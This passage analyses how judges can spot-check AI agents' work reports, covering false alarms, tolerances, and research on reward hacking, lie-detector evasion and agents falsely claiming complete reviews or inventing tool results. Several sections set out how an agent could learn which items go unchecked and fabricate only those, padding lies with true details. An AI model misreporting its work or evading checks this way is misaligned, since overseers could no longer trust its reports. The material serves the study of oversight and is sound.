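Vets use the same kind of calculation when they test part of a herd with an imperfect test, as *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research* describes. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), which proposes sampled proofs that a language model ran as claimed, uses a simpler upper limit, the probability that the sample misses every false step plus the probability that a false step passes its check. This works well when a cryptographic proof makes the second probability tiny, but a person or AI model reading log files will make more mistakes.

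Suppose first that the judge raises no false alarms but misses one in five of the fabrications it checks (m = 0.2). With 20 checks of 200 items, the chance of catching a single fabrication falls from 10% to 8%, and the penalty needed to deter it rises from 9 to 11.5 times the gain. The judge needs 25 checks to get back to 10%. For ten fabrications, the chance of catching at least one falls from 66% to 57%.

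More checks can't make up for every missed fabrication. Even if the judge re-checked all 200 items, a single fabrication would go undetected one time in five, so the penalty would still have to be at least a quarter of the gain. The model in Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang's *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) also requires the expected fine to exceed the expected profit even when an inspection is certain.

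### What false alarms cost an honest agent

Suppose the judge never misses a fabrication it checks, but 2% of its re-checks of true items give a false alarm. An honest report then passes all 20 checks with probability 0.98^20, or about 0.67, so about 33% of honest reports show at least one mismatch.

A report with one fabrication shows a mismatch about 40% of the time, which isn't much more often than an honest report does. If half of all reports are honest and half contain one fabrication, a mismatch raises the chance that the agent fabricated something from 50% to only 55%.

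The judge could wait for two mismatches before imposing a penalty, which reduces the share of honest reports it penalises to about 6%. But an agent with one fabrication now avoids a penalty unless a false alarm supplies another mismatch, so the judge penalises it only about 8.6% of the time. The rule works much better against an agent that fabricates a lot. The judge penalises an agent with ten fabrications 41% of the time and one with fifty about 99% of the time.

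To see what this does to the penalty, write A for the chance that the judge penalises an honest report and B for the chance that it penalises one with a fabrication. An honest agent now loses A × R on average. Honesty is at least as good as fabricating when

R/G ≥ (1 − B)/(B − A).

The extra risk of fabricating, B − A, deters the agent. Under the two-mismatch rule, this risk is only 2.6 percentage points, so the penalty has to be about 35 times the gain.

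A better option is to re-check every mismatch a second time and penalise the agent only if the item fails again. If the two re-checks err independently, a true item fails both with probability 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. The judge then penalises fewer than 1% of honest reports and does, on average, less than half an extra re-check per honest report.

| When the judge penalises | Honest reports penalised | Reports with one fabrication penalised | Penalty needed ÷ gain | Honest agent's average loss ÷ gain |
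|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one mismatch | 33% | 40% | 9 | 3.0 |
| After two mismatches | 6.0% | 8.6% | 35 | 2.1 |
| After one mismatch that a second re-check confirms | 0.8% | 10.7% | 9 | 0.07 |

Animal-health surveys rely on follow-up tests in the same way. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains that analysts usually assume no false positives, because vets investigate each positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. Without those follow-up tests, the assumption may be unreasonable.

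Repeating a re-check doesn't help if the same error recurs. If an engineer has edited the configuration file since the agent read it, the file will contradict the agent's report however often the judge opens it. If half of the false alarms come from lasting changes like this, the judge still penalises about 18% of honest reports. The judge should use a different source for the second re-check, such as the file's version history.

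### How false alarms limit the penalty

A heavy penalty can make up for rare checks only if the judge seldom imposes it by mistake. Suppose a contractor earns H for an honest report, but earns nothing and loses R if penalised. If the judge penalises every mismatch without confirming it, an honest contractor is better off refusing the job once R exceeds about twice H. If the judge confirms each mismatch first, that threshold rises to 124 times H.

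False alarms in training can do harm even if an AI agent cannot refuse. A developer that gives low scores to a third of honest reports might teach the model to leave out anything that could change before the re-check.

Whoever sets the penalty may not be harmed by false accusations. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* shows that a firm in this position prefers severe penalties and little detection, while a planner who counts the harm to honest people prefers the opposite. In that model, the best amount of checking is just enough to deter cheating, since any more only adds false accusations.

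With more checks, the judge must also allow more mismatches before penalising a report. With 100 checks and a 2% false-alarm rate, 87% of honest reports show at least one mismatch and 60% show at least two. To penalise only about 5% of honest reports, the judge would have to require at least five mismatches. Disease surveys set similar limits. In *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, investigators who test 500 people for tapeworm infection can be confident that fewer than 1% are infected only if fewer than 15 test positive.

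To set such a threshold, the judge has to know its false-alarm rate. If it overestimates the rate, it will dismiss real fabrications as noise, and if it underestimates the rate, it will blame honest agents. It could measure the rate by re-checking observations it already knows are true. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a standard approach in which the inspector fixes a false-alarm rate, finds the test that misses the fewest violations at that rate against the cleverest violator, and then chooses the best rate.

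### Tolerances, and what they let through

When a tool's output varies, the judge can accept any reported result close enough to its own. It can decide how close by running the tool several times on the same input and seeing how much the results differ.

*Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification* (Alimoğlu, 2026) tested this with a language model that answered factual questions. A program measured the distance between two answers' *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. Identical texts have a distance of zero. Alimoğlu ran the model three times on each of 30 questions, used half of the questions to set a tolerance of 0.608, and tested it on the other half. The program accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions.

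The tolerance failed against more careful fabrications. When Alimoğlu had a model write confident false answers to the question actually asked, 27 of 29 passed a comparison with five fresh runs. One answer reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles, yet its distance from a correct answer was 0.115, while honest answers typically differed by 0.088. The distance was small because an embedding mostly captures a text's subject, and both texts were about the same battles.

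Running the model more often didn't help. With one fresh run, 26 of 29 fabrications passed. Extra runs estimate the distance more precisely, but a false answer that really is within the tolerance will still pass.

A tolerance fitted to each question did better. Alimoğlu measured how far the five fresh runs were from one another, and rejected any answer whose typical distance from them exceeded their average distance from one another by more than one standard deviation. This caught 19 of the 29 fabrications and rejected none of 15 honest answers. With only three fresh runs, it wrongly rejected three of the 15, because three runs are too few to estimate normal variation well. The answer with the reversed battles still passed. The samples are small, but they show that a fixed tolerance loose enough for the noisiest question lets through fabrications that a fitted one catches.

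A tolerance for small differences in numbers can also let a false report pass. Suppose the judge accepts any count of payments within five of its own, because the database changes during the count. If three payments went through the old server last week, an agent can report zero and pass. An error of three matters a great deal to this decision when the true count is three, but not when it is 4,000. The judge should therefore set the tolerance separately for each item and allow none where a small difference could change its decision.

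An agent might also shift many numbers slightly, all in the same direction. Nuclear inspectors who compare a plant's figures with their own measurements check the overall difference as well as each item. If an agent shifts 20 numbers by one standard deviation of the honest error, no single number stands out. But the shifts add up while independent honest errors mostly cancel out, so the total is off by about 4.5 of its own standard deviations.

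Reducing the variation is often better than tolerating it. In an early run, Alimoğlu found two honest answers 0.95 apart because the program had picked up settings from the computer it ran on. Fixing the instructions cut the false-alarm rate on the test questions from 15.6% to 2.2%. Karvonen and colleagues gave the original run and the re-run the same random seed, after which more than 98% of the *tokens* (words or parts of words) matched exactly. For one model, the tolerance they set using honest runs on several types of hardware was too loose to reliably detect a small change in how randomly the model chose its words. Using the same hardware and software for both runs solved this.

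### Earlier checks and stored copies

If false alarms occur because records change after the agent reads them, the judge can reduce them by re-checking sooner. Suppose each record has a 1% chance of changing on any given day. If the judge re-checks 20 items one day after the agent looked at them, about 18% of honest reports will show at least one mismatch. If it waits a week, about 76% will.

In the payment-server case, the agent could register each observation as it makes it, and the judge could draw part of its sample every evening. The judge should then keep its choices secret until the investigation is over. Otherwise, the agent can wait until the judge has used up its checks and then fabricate safely.

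If a tool outside the agent's control saves a copy of each file as the agent opens it, the judge can compare the report with exactly what the agent saw, even if the check happens much later. A copy made when the agent submits its report is less useful, because some files may have changed by then.

### A debate judge with a fallible fact-checker

A few imperfect checks can be worse than none. In a 2026 experiment, two copies of the language model Llama 3.3 70B debated questions about three fictional worlds. Both debaters had a page-long description of the world in question. The judge didn't, but it could send a few factual claims to an *oracle*, a third copy of the model that had the description. The oracle labeled each claim as supported, contradicted or not addressed by the description.

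One judge was another copy of the 70-billion-parameter model, and the other was an 8-billion-parameter model. The experimenter wrote 106 questions with a model's help and ran three debates on each, for 318 debates per setting. The table shows how often the debater arguing for the wrong answer won.

| Judge | No queries | 1 query | 2 queries | 5 queries | 20 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion parameters | 1.9% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 5.3% | 0.0% |
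| 8 billion parameters | 18.6% | 21.4% | 26.1% | 23.0% | not tested |

With two queries, the stronger judge was wrong in about 30 debates, compared with six when it had no queries. The result for 20 queries comes from only 39 debates. At the no-query error rate, the judge would probably have made at most one mistake in them, so this result doesn't show that 20 queries are better than none.

The experimenter read the debates that a judge got right without queries and wrong with them, and found two causes. One was that the judge asked about a true or nearly true statement by the honest debater, and the oracle called it false. This happened in about 60% of the stronger judge's cases. In one of them, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The text said the government had paid but didn't mention a dispute, and the oracle answered no, which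 counted against the honest debater.

The other cause accounted for about 80% of the weaker judge's cases. The judge asked about a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, the oracle correctly confirmed it, and the judge gave that debater too much credit.

Unlike a random spot-check, the experiment let the judge choose its own queries, so it could pick only the claims that caught its attention. The oracle was a language model and was sometimes wrong about a text in front of it. The models were also small by 2026 standards, and the experimenter expects a more capable judge to give less weight to irrelevant facts. Still, the judge in the payment-server case could make the same mistake if it took 20 confirmed but trivial items as support for the recommendation.

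### AI verifiers and altered evidence

Using an AI model for the re-checks saves work, but the model may miss fabrications that a simple program would catch. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) studies AI agents that change network router settings. Its system, EvidenceNet, collects readings from the routers afterwards and determines whether the job is done. It records each reading's source and treats all earlier readings as out of date whenever an agent changes a setting.

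In one test, the researchers gave the system 27 sets of readings that looked satisfactory but came from the wrong router, had been swapped for others, or were out of date. A method that checked only the content accepted all 27, while fixed rules that checked source and time rejected them all.

The researchers then looked for defects that these rules didn't cover. They took six defect-free evidence files from successful jobs and made four altered versions of each. One version contained an outdated snapshot, and another attributed output to a command that wasn't on the agreed list. A third contained a reading that a later reading contradicted, and the fourth presented a monitoring summary as raw router output. The defects were visible in the files, but all 24 altered files passed EvidenceNet's existing rules.

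Two AI verifiers, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark, judged every file three times. The researchers hid which files they had altered, shuffled the order and ran each judgement separately. Both verifiers accepted all 30 files, of which six were sound and 24 altered. A simple rule-based checker, whose rules the researchers had set before the test, accepted the six sound files and rejected the rest.

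The checker had an advantage because the researchers wrote it for these four defects, and it would probably miss other kinds. The test covered only six tasks and two models, so it doesn't show that AI verifiers always fail. Asking the same verifier again would not have helped, because each one gave the same verdict on a file all three times. Requiring both verifiers to agree would not have helped either, because they made the same mistakes. The researchers recommend fixed rules for any defect that people can define precisely. Nobody has yet tested whether AI verifiers add anything beyond such rules. Testing this would require unfamiliar evidence for which nobody has an exact check.

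## Fabricating only what cannot be checked

Even a judge whose re-checks are always right learns nothing from them about items it can't re-check. The payment-server report has 80 such items, including the phone calls. In most of the calculations so far, the judge could re-check any of the 200 items. In the original case, it draws all 20 checks from the 120 checkable items, so each of those has a one-in-six chance of being re-checked and the other 80 have none.

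### The same five fabrications in different places

Suppose the agent fabricates five items without knowing which ones the judge can check. The judge will re-check 20 of the 200 items, and as far as the agent knows, any item could be among them. The detection probability is therefore the same as if the judge had drawn from the whole report, about 0.41, and a penalty of 1.4 times the gain is enough to deter the agent.

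An agent that can tell which items can be checked will put all five fabrications among the 80 that can't. The judge's sample then can't contain any of them, so P is zero and no penalty will deter the agent.

| Fabrications among the 120 checkable items | Fabrications among the 80 uncheckable items | Detection probability | Penalty needed ÷ gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.42 | 1.4 |
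| 1 | 4 | 0.17 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | no penalty is enough |

More checks don't change the last row. If the judge re-checked all 120 checkable items, it would have a 99% chance of catching the agent that placed its five fabrications blindly, but it would still never catch the agent that fabricated only what could not be checked.

Drawing from all 200 items wouldn't help either. Karamuk and colleagues point out that their formula gives the chance of selecting a bad item, which equals the chance of detecting it only if the reviewer recognises it as bad. A sample from the whole report would include at least one of five invented phone calls 41% of the time, but the judge couldn't tell that it was invented. The judge also can't count every unverifiable phone call as a failure, as Karamuk and colleagues' protocol does with items the contractor can't open, because an honest agent would fail too.

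The agent may not need to falsify the most important item. It could lie in item 14 about the fallback line in the checkout service's configuration file, but the judge might check that item. It could instead report the file accurately and invent a phone call in which an engineer says the line is a leftover that no longer does anything. The company may well switch the server off in either case.

### When the agent is not quite sure

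An agent often has only a good guess about what the judge can check. Suppose it is 90% sure that nobody recorded its call with the woman in accounts. If there is a recording, the judge has a one-in-six chance of checking the item, so the agent puts its risk at 0.1 × 1/6, or about 1.7%. The penalty needed to deter it is 59 times the gain.

In general, if the agent is certain to degree c that an item is uncheckable, the detection probability it expects is (1 − c)/6, and the penalty must be at least

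R/G = 6/(1 − c) − 1.

| Agent's certainty that the item is uncheckable | Detection probability it expects | Penalty needed ÷ gain | Penalty needed ÷ gain if the judge re-checks all 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.7% | 5 | 0 |
| 40% | 10% | 9 | 0.7 |
| 75% | 4.2% | 23 | 3 |
| 90% | 1.7% | 59 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.17% | 599 | 99 |
| 100% | 0 | no penalty is enough | no penalty is enough |

The 40% row describes an agent that knows only that 80 of the 200 items are uncheckable, and the required penalty is nine times the gain, as before. The penalty rises slowly at first, to 11 times the gain at 50% certainty, then more and more steeply without limit. It roughly doubles each time the agent halves its remaining doubt. A contractor with 20G of future business to lose stays honest only while its certainty is below about 71%.

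If an agent is 90% certain that an item cannot be checked, a judge that re-checked all 120 items, six times the work, would still need a penalty of nine times the gain to deter fabrication. Making the agent slightly less sure which items are checkable can therefore deter fabrication more than a lot of extra checking.

The agent's average certainty understates the problem, because it can choose where to lie. If it is 90% sure about most of the 80 items but 99% sure about one of the phone calls, it can put its fabrication there.

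These penalties depend on the risk the agent believes it faces, which can differ from its actual risk because the agent may be wrong about what the judge can check. An agent that wrongly thinks a log has been deleted may fabricate an entry despite a heavy penalty, and the judge then has its usual one-in-six chance of catching it. An agent that wrongly thinks the company records every call may stay honest even though the judge could never have caught a lie about one.

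### How an agent could tell the items apart

The simplest way for an agent to learn what gets checked is to read the judge's rules. If the company publishes a policy that reviewers compare reports with stored logs and configuration files, any agent that reads it knows that it can safely make up phone calls. An agent doesn't have to be very capable to use a rule like this.

An agent can also often tell from the kind of item whether its report can be checked. A file usually still exists after the agent has read it, while a conversation often leaves no record. A language model has probably read enough about offices and computers to make this distinction without help. Borderline cases take more knowledge, such as whether a web archive is likely to have copied a particular page.

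A single disclosed sample can be enough to show an agent that some kinds of item are exempt from checking. Suppose the judge shows the agent which 20 items it re-checked, and all of them concern stored records. If the judge had drawn from all 200 items, a sample with none of the 80 uncheckable ones would come up only about once in 55,000 draws. An agent with no memory of earlier jobs could still learn the pattern in training, where it would never receive a low score for making up a phone call.

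Finally, an agent with access to the company's systems could look at the judge's tools. It might see that the phone system doesn't record calls, or that the server deletes its traffic logs after a day. It could also make evidence uncheckable, for example by phoning a member of staff instead of emailing them.

A more capable agent probably gains most from examining the judge's tools and working out the borderline cases. It gains little over a weaker one from published rules, which both can read equally well, but it may learn faster from past checks. A spot-check that deters today's agent could therefore fail against its successor even if the company doesn't change the checks.

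### Letting the report direct the checks

In Carroll and Egorov's scheme, a job candidate chooses how likely they are to get a mathematics test or a coding test, and the firm learns the candidate's level in both skills from one test. This stops working if the firm can never test one of the skills.

To stop someone with a mathematics skill of 0.6 from falsely claiming a coding skill of 0.2, the firm had to give the coding test a quarter of the time. If it can't give that test at all, it can't rely on any claim of coding skill.

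Inferring the untested skill from the candidate's chosen odds would be worse than ignoring that skill. The candidate with a mathematics skill of 0.6 and a coding skill of 0.2 could ask for the mathematics test with probability 0.375. The firm would measure 0.6 and infer a coding skill of 1, for a total of 1.6. When the firm could also test coding, he had a 62.5% chance of a coding test, which would have measured 0.2 and led the firm to infer a total of only 0.32. On average, the firm's estimate equaled his true total of 0.8. Without the coding test, the firm always infers 1.6.

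The same limit applies to the payment server. The agent's report can help the judge choose among the 120 checkable items, but it can't make the other 80 more credible.

### Reading too much into a clean sample

Suppose the judge re-checks a random 20 of the 120 checkable items and finds them all true. If 16 of the 120 were fabricated, a sample of this size would miss them all only 4.3% of the time, so the judge can rule out 16 or more at 95% confidence. The judge can't extend this bound of about an eighth to the whole report, because the sample would have looked exactly the same if the agent had invented all 80 uncheckable items. For the whole report, the judge can rule out only a total above 95 false items (15 + 80).

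Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove a similar result about training a model with an automatic checker that accepts some wrong answers. The complete training record has the same probability distribution whether all the accepted answers are right or some are wrong. Any alarm based on that record is therefore equally likely to go off in either case. Even someone who knows that some accepted answers are wrong can't tell from the record which ones.

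This assumes that the checker is the only source of information about what is correct. A judge can also learn about the agent from its checkable items and use that to decide how far to trust the rest. Suppose 60 out of 100 agents are honest and the other 40 fabricate ten items each. If those 40 place their fabrications blindly, only about 14 of their reports pass a spot-check. A report that passes is then 82% likely to be honest, up from 60% before the check, so the judge has good reason to trust the phone calls more too.

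If the 40 dishonest agents fabricate only uncheckable items, all of their reports pass, and the chance that an agent whose report passes is honest stays at 60%. A judge that wrongly assumed they were fabricating blindly would put that chance at 82%, which is less accurate than the 60% it would have estimated without checking anything.

If half of the dishonest agents are selective, the chance that an agent is honest after one clean sample is 69%. Further clean samples from the same agent gradually rule out blind fabrication, but the 20 selective agents pass every check, so the chance can never rise above 60 out of 80, or 75%.

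A selective agent can also use true details to make a false item more convincing. Because it has read the company's files, it can describe a made-up call in which the woman in accounts mentions a refund job by its exact name and the date it last ran. The judge can check both details and find them correct, which makes the call seem real even though neither detail shows that it took place. The agent can also add as many true file observations as it likes, since they take little effort and make the report look thorough.

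### What partial checking teaches a model

The same gap can appear in training. Suppose a developer gives the agent a low reward whenever a re-check finds a false item. Two reports with the same 120 checkable items then earn the same reward on average, whatever the other 80 items contain. The re-checks give the agent no reason to describe its phone calls truthfully, and if another part of the reward favours persuasive detail, the agent has a reason to invent calls.

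Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace a string of digits according to given rules, using a checker that read only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that had the last two digits right and the earlier ones wrong, so a model that copied the hint got full reward. After training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, but only 2.2% were entirely correct. The researchers made this result more likely by starting with a model they had already trained partly on such wrong answers.

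They largely fixed the problem by auditing complete answers. When they audited a random quarter of the accepted answers during training and used the results to correct the model, 95.2% of its answers were correct. But those audits could examine every digit, which the developer of the payment-server agent can't do for phone calls that left no record. Moya and colleagues also prove that no correction based only on the checker's verdicts can guarantee fewer accepted errors without sometimes reducing the number of correct answers.

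A developer might still hope that honesty about checkable items will spread to uncheckable ones. The model uses the same weights to describe a configuration file and a phone call, so training on one is likely to affect the other. A habit of always reporting what it observed may also be easier to learn than one with an exception for whatever the judge can't check.

An experiment on cheating in programming problems gives some support to this hope. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model that could pass a weak check with a wrong solution by supplying its own test function. During training, they ran the real tests on a third of the answers that passed the weak check and penalised the cheats they caught. When the audits were well chosen, cheating almost disappeared, and by the end fewer than 0.4% of the model's answers contained their own test function. The audits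 never penalised a correct solution for including one, so the model had stopped including them even where it would not have been penalised.

It mattered a great deal which answers were audited. When Li and colleagues picked the same share of passing answers at random, 46% to 56% of the model's answers were still cheats at the end of training, compared with 53% without audits. The training method compares several answers to the same problem, so a cheat gains most when few of the others pass. The successful audits started with groups in which few answers passed. Li and colleagues assumed that the real tests were reliable, and warn that a check with blind spots would push the model towards those blind spots.

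The behavior that spreads from one kind of item to another may also not be honesty. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to say whether a short program was correct or buggy. A model could prove that a program was buggy by giving an input on which it failed, but the training rewarded the verdict "correct" without any check. Similarly, the agent in the payment case can prove that something uses the old server by pointing to a file, but it can't prove that nothing does.

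In one run, a model trained only on buggy programs soon correctly called most of them buggy. But within 30 training steps it had also stopped calling any correct programs correct, although it had previously recognized 80% of them. It had learned to give one verdict more often, whether or not it was true. Similarly, an agent that learns to write "I could not confirm this" about missing files might start to write it about phone calls it really made.

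Whether the models learned to bluff depended mainly on the reward for each answer. One model's proofs of a bug were valid 73.5% of the time, so the reward for a valid proof had to be at least 1/0.735, or about 1.36, times the reward for an unchecked "correct" for attempting a proof to be the better choice on average. Across seven set-ups with programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run above this threshold ended with the model bluffing on almost everything, but many runs well below it did. In some runs just below it, the model's ability to find proofs improved quickly enough for it to recover.

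Rewarding proofs too heavily also did harm. When the reward was three times the value at which a proof and a bluff earned the same on average, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. In the logic puzzles, where both verdicts could be proved, rewarding only valid proofs kept the models 90% to 99.5% honest. That approach won't work for a phone call that left no evidence, because the agent can't prove what happened.

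The models that bluffed on the logic puzzles still represented the right answers internally. Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier that could identify the right answer from a model's internal activity. After ten models had learned to bluff, the same classifier still separated the two kinds of puzzle well. This suggests that an agent could misreport its phone calls while still representing what was said.

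In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) produced both honesty and evasion with the same basic set-up. They trained models on questions that had one truthful and one deceptive answer, and used a lie detector based on the models' internal activity to help label the answers. An undetected lie scored 2, the truth 1, and a detected lie −1. By the deterrence condition, catching a third of lies should have been enough to make honesty the better choice.

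Training with a lie detector wasn't enough on its own to make the models honest, because they learned which lies it missed. When the detector caught 57% of the lies in the original data, a model that learned by trying out its own answers lied 93% of the time, and almost all of its lies got past the detector. When the detector caught 95%, the model lied 8% of the time. A detector that caught about 70% could also produce honest models if the training kept them close to their starting behaviour. When training barely restrained it this way, one model gave every answer in a vague template that began with a note of caution and the words "Initial reports suggest". Models that learned from fixed pairs of answers instead of their own attempts lied less than 25% of the time at realistic detection rates.

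These experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and none trained an agent on reports that mixed checkable and uncheckable observations. They suggest that honesty is more likely to spread from checkable observations to uncheckable ones when the model can't easily tell the two apart and gains little from an undetected lie. A phone call and a configuration file are easy to tell apart, so a developer shouldn't count on honesty about files spreading to phone calls. Re-checks can't show whether it has, because a model that is honest about everything and one that is honest only about files would get the same results.

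### Whether false items must fit the true ones

The uncheckable items an agent invents still have to be consistent with the rest of its report. Suppose the agent reports no traffic to the old server between two and three on Tuesday morning, but a payment went through at 2:14. Nobody recorded the traffic, but the payment left a row in the old server's database. If the report mentions that row, the judge can see the contradiction without re-checking anything.

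The agent could also falsify the row, but the judge has a one-in-six chance of catching that by checking it. If the false reading contradicts three stored records and the report has to cover them all, the agent must falsify all three. The judge then has a 42% chance of checking at least one of them, so a penalty of 1.4 times the gain is enough to deter the lie, even though the reading itself can't be checked.

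Comparing a report with other records works best against an agent that fills gaps without looking at those records. A more careful agent has read the same records as the judge, and usually more of them, so it can invent a quiet hour on a morning when no payment went through to contradict it.

In Carroll and Egorov's example, when the firm chose in advance which skill to test, it learned nothing about the other, because the two skills were unrelated. So how much the judge can learn about a phone call by re-checking a file depends on how closely the two are connected. If the agent reports that the woman in accounts said refunds moved to the new system in spring, the judge can check whether the new system contains refunds from then on. This would help show whether the claim about refunds is true, but not whether she made it.

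If the agent reports a call in which she said she knew of no spreadsheet that used the old server, a checker may have nothing to compare the report with. She could have said this even if such a spreadsheet existed, so finding one wouldn't prove that the agent invented the call. Many of the observations behind a recommendation to switch the server off are hard to check for the same reason, because they report that someone looked for a dependency and didn't find one.

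The invented call about the fallback line fits the true evidence even better. The configuration file does list the old server, so a judge that re-checks item 14 will find that the agent reported it correctly. Without the call, that line would be a reason to keep the server running. The engineer's supposed explanation removes this apparent conflict with the agent's recommendation, so a judge that looks only for contradictions will find the report more consistent with the lie than without it.

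## How AI agents and people misreport in practice

No published study seems to show an AI agent doing ordinary work and fabricating only the items its judge can't check. Researchers have found many agents that misreport their work, but they could count only the false statements they were able to check. The best evidence that false reports shift to things that can't be checked comes from people, especially taxpayers.

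### Claims to have read every file

Smyth and colleagues gave agents five long but feasible reviewing jobs: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, vetting a collection of mathematical proofs, doing a security audit, reviewing server configuration, and deciding whether a payments service was ready to ship. The files for each job fit in every model's context window. The instructions put no pressure on the agent to lie, and asked it to say how it had scoped its review. Twelve models did each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three of the jobs, which left 1,140 runs.

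A program counted a file as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the agent. By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 774 runs, or 67.9%. An AI judge compared the report from each of these runs with the list of unread files. Of the 774 reports, 409 falsely claimed a complete review and 213 didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% misled the reader. The other 152 admitted the gap.

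The rate was above half for every model, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, but the models misled in different ways. Opus 5 admitted 25 gaps, falsely claimed a complete review 36 times, and never left a gap unmentioned. Grok-4.6 made only eight false claims but left 54 gaps unmentioned. A judge can catch a false claim by checking the log for the unread file, but it needs its own list of the files to notice an unmentioned gap.

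Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had read at least part of every file. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed 77%, but their readers knew that the review was incomplete.

Some agents that claimed to have reviewed everything had read less than a tenth of the material, while others had read nearly all of it. A few random checks against the log would expose the agents that had read little, but would probably miss those that had read nearly everything. A judge with a complete log doesn't have to sample, though, because a program can look up every file.

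Smyth and colleagues did another 1,200 runs with six of the models, either requiring the agent to delegate parts of the job to helper agents or forbidding it to delegate. Agents completed more reviews when they delegated, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete still misled the reader, depending on the model. More capable models were no more honest about gaps in their reviews than weaker ones from the same company.

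Smyth and colleagues suggest two explanations. During training, graders may have rewarded reports that only looked finished because they couldn't tell them from finished work. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did what they claimed, and never learned to separate doing the work from saying it was done. OpenAI blamed the first problem for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released later, still misled the reader in 94% of their incomplete reviews.

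These rates come from jobs built to test thoroughness. Smyth and colleagues spread the evidence across many connected files, partly because simpler collections did not reliably produce false claims, and they refined the jobs mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. A short, simple job would probably produce fewer false reports. Smyth and colleagues also cite an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions in which inaccurate self-reports made up about 23% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. That figure is a share of the misaligned episodes, not of all sessions, so it doesn't measure how often users receive a false report.

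### When a tool returns half the data, or none

Agents may also report false results because a tool has failed. Kaynar and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, gave four agents 30 tasks that used real files, databases and a small web server, and made one tool fail in each run. The researchers knew the right answer to every task and had left the agents another way to reach it. In 2,100 runs with faults, the agents gave the right answer 45.6% of the time, admitted failure or gave no result 37.1% of the time, and confidently stated something false 17.3% of the time. The rate of confident false statements ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024.

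The kind of fault made more difference than the model. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% of runs ended in a confident false answer. In one case, an agent received only half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When the system refused permission to open a file, 15.3% of runs ended in a false answer and 78.1% in an honest report of failure.

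To check that the returned data caused this difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool sent back. Agents gave false answers in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data was unavailable. In 91% of the runs where a call returned partial or garbled data, agents repeated the call at most once.

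Much of the 38.3% is therefore error, while the 15.3% after a refused permission is closer to fabrication. A penalty for fabrication may do little about the most common kind of false report, because it is unintentional.

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a *monitor*, a second, stronger model that follows the agent's work after an error message appears and can tell the agent to change its approach. Before the agent submits its answer, a program looks for the answer's main numbers in the tools' output and recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved. The monitor then checks only whether the answer addresses the question. If any of these checks fails, the agent can revise its answer once.

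The program was added because an earlier monitor, which asked a model whether the answer was fabricated, did badly. Of 118 answers it rejected, 46 were wrong and 39 were right. The table shows how often runs ended in a confident false answer under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | All faults | Partial data |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Agent told never to invent a value | 13.7% | 40% |
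| Monitor without the model's final check | 13.4% | 40.7% |
| Full monitor | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| Agent acts without writing out its reasoning | 25.6% | 52% |

The full monitor also raised the share of right answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. The false answers it missed were mostly based on partial data. A shortened table produces no error message, so the monitor did not step in during 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. The final check didn't help much either, because the monitor compared the answer with the agent's log, which was incomplete. If the tool returned only half the rows, a total of those rows matched the log.

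Telling the agent never to invent a value had a similar limit. The instruction cut false answers from 15% to 6% when the agent was denied permission, but did not reduce them when data was missing without warning. An agent that doesn't know its data is incomplete can follow the instruction and still report a false total.

### Answers written before the tool ran

Some false reports come from the software around the model. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested thirteen models with simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools, looking for agents that stated a tool's result without having run any tool. The rate was zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3, a model based on Llama 3.1. The true rates are probably higher, because the simple set of rules used to detect these cases missed about a third of those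 that AI judges found.

The test software caused much of this. A model asked about the weather in Mumbai might write an instruction to run the weather tool and then, in the same piece of text, a final answer with a temperature. The software gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without running the tool. In 462 of the 469 commercial-model runs where no tool ran, the model had written an instruction and a final answer together. Qwen2.5-14B ran tools in 61% of tasks with this software and in 93.5% with the standard tool-calling interface.

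The model still stated a temperature that no tool had returned, and knowing the cause would not help a judge who relied on it. But the remedy is different, because the developer can make the software pause after each instruction and wait for the tool. That should prevent most of these inventions without spot-checks or penalties. A developer who started by penalising false reports might put a lot of effort into training away a fault in its own software.

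Simulated tools don't seem to be the reason models answer confidently without a successful tool call. In a small pilot, four OpenAI models did the same 80 tasks with simulated tools and with real ones. They gave such answers in 13.8% of the simulated runs and 11.6% of the real ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

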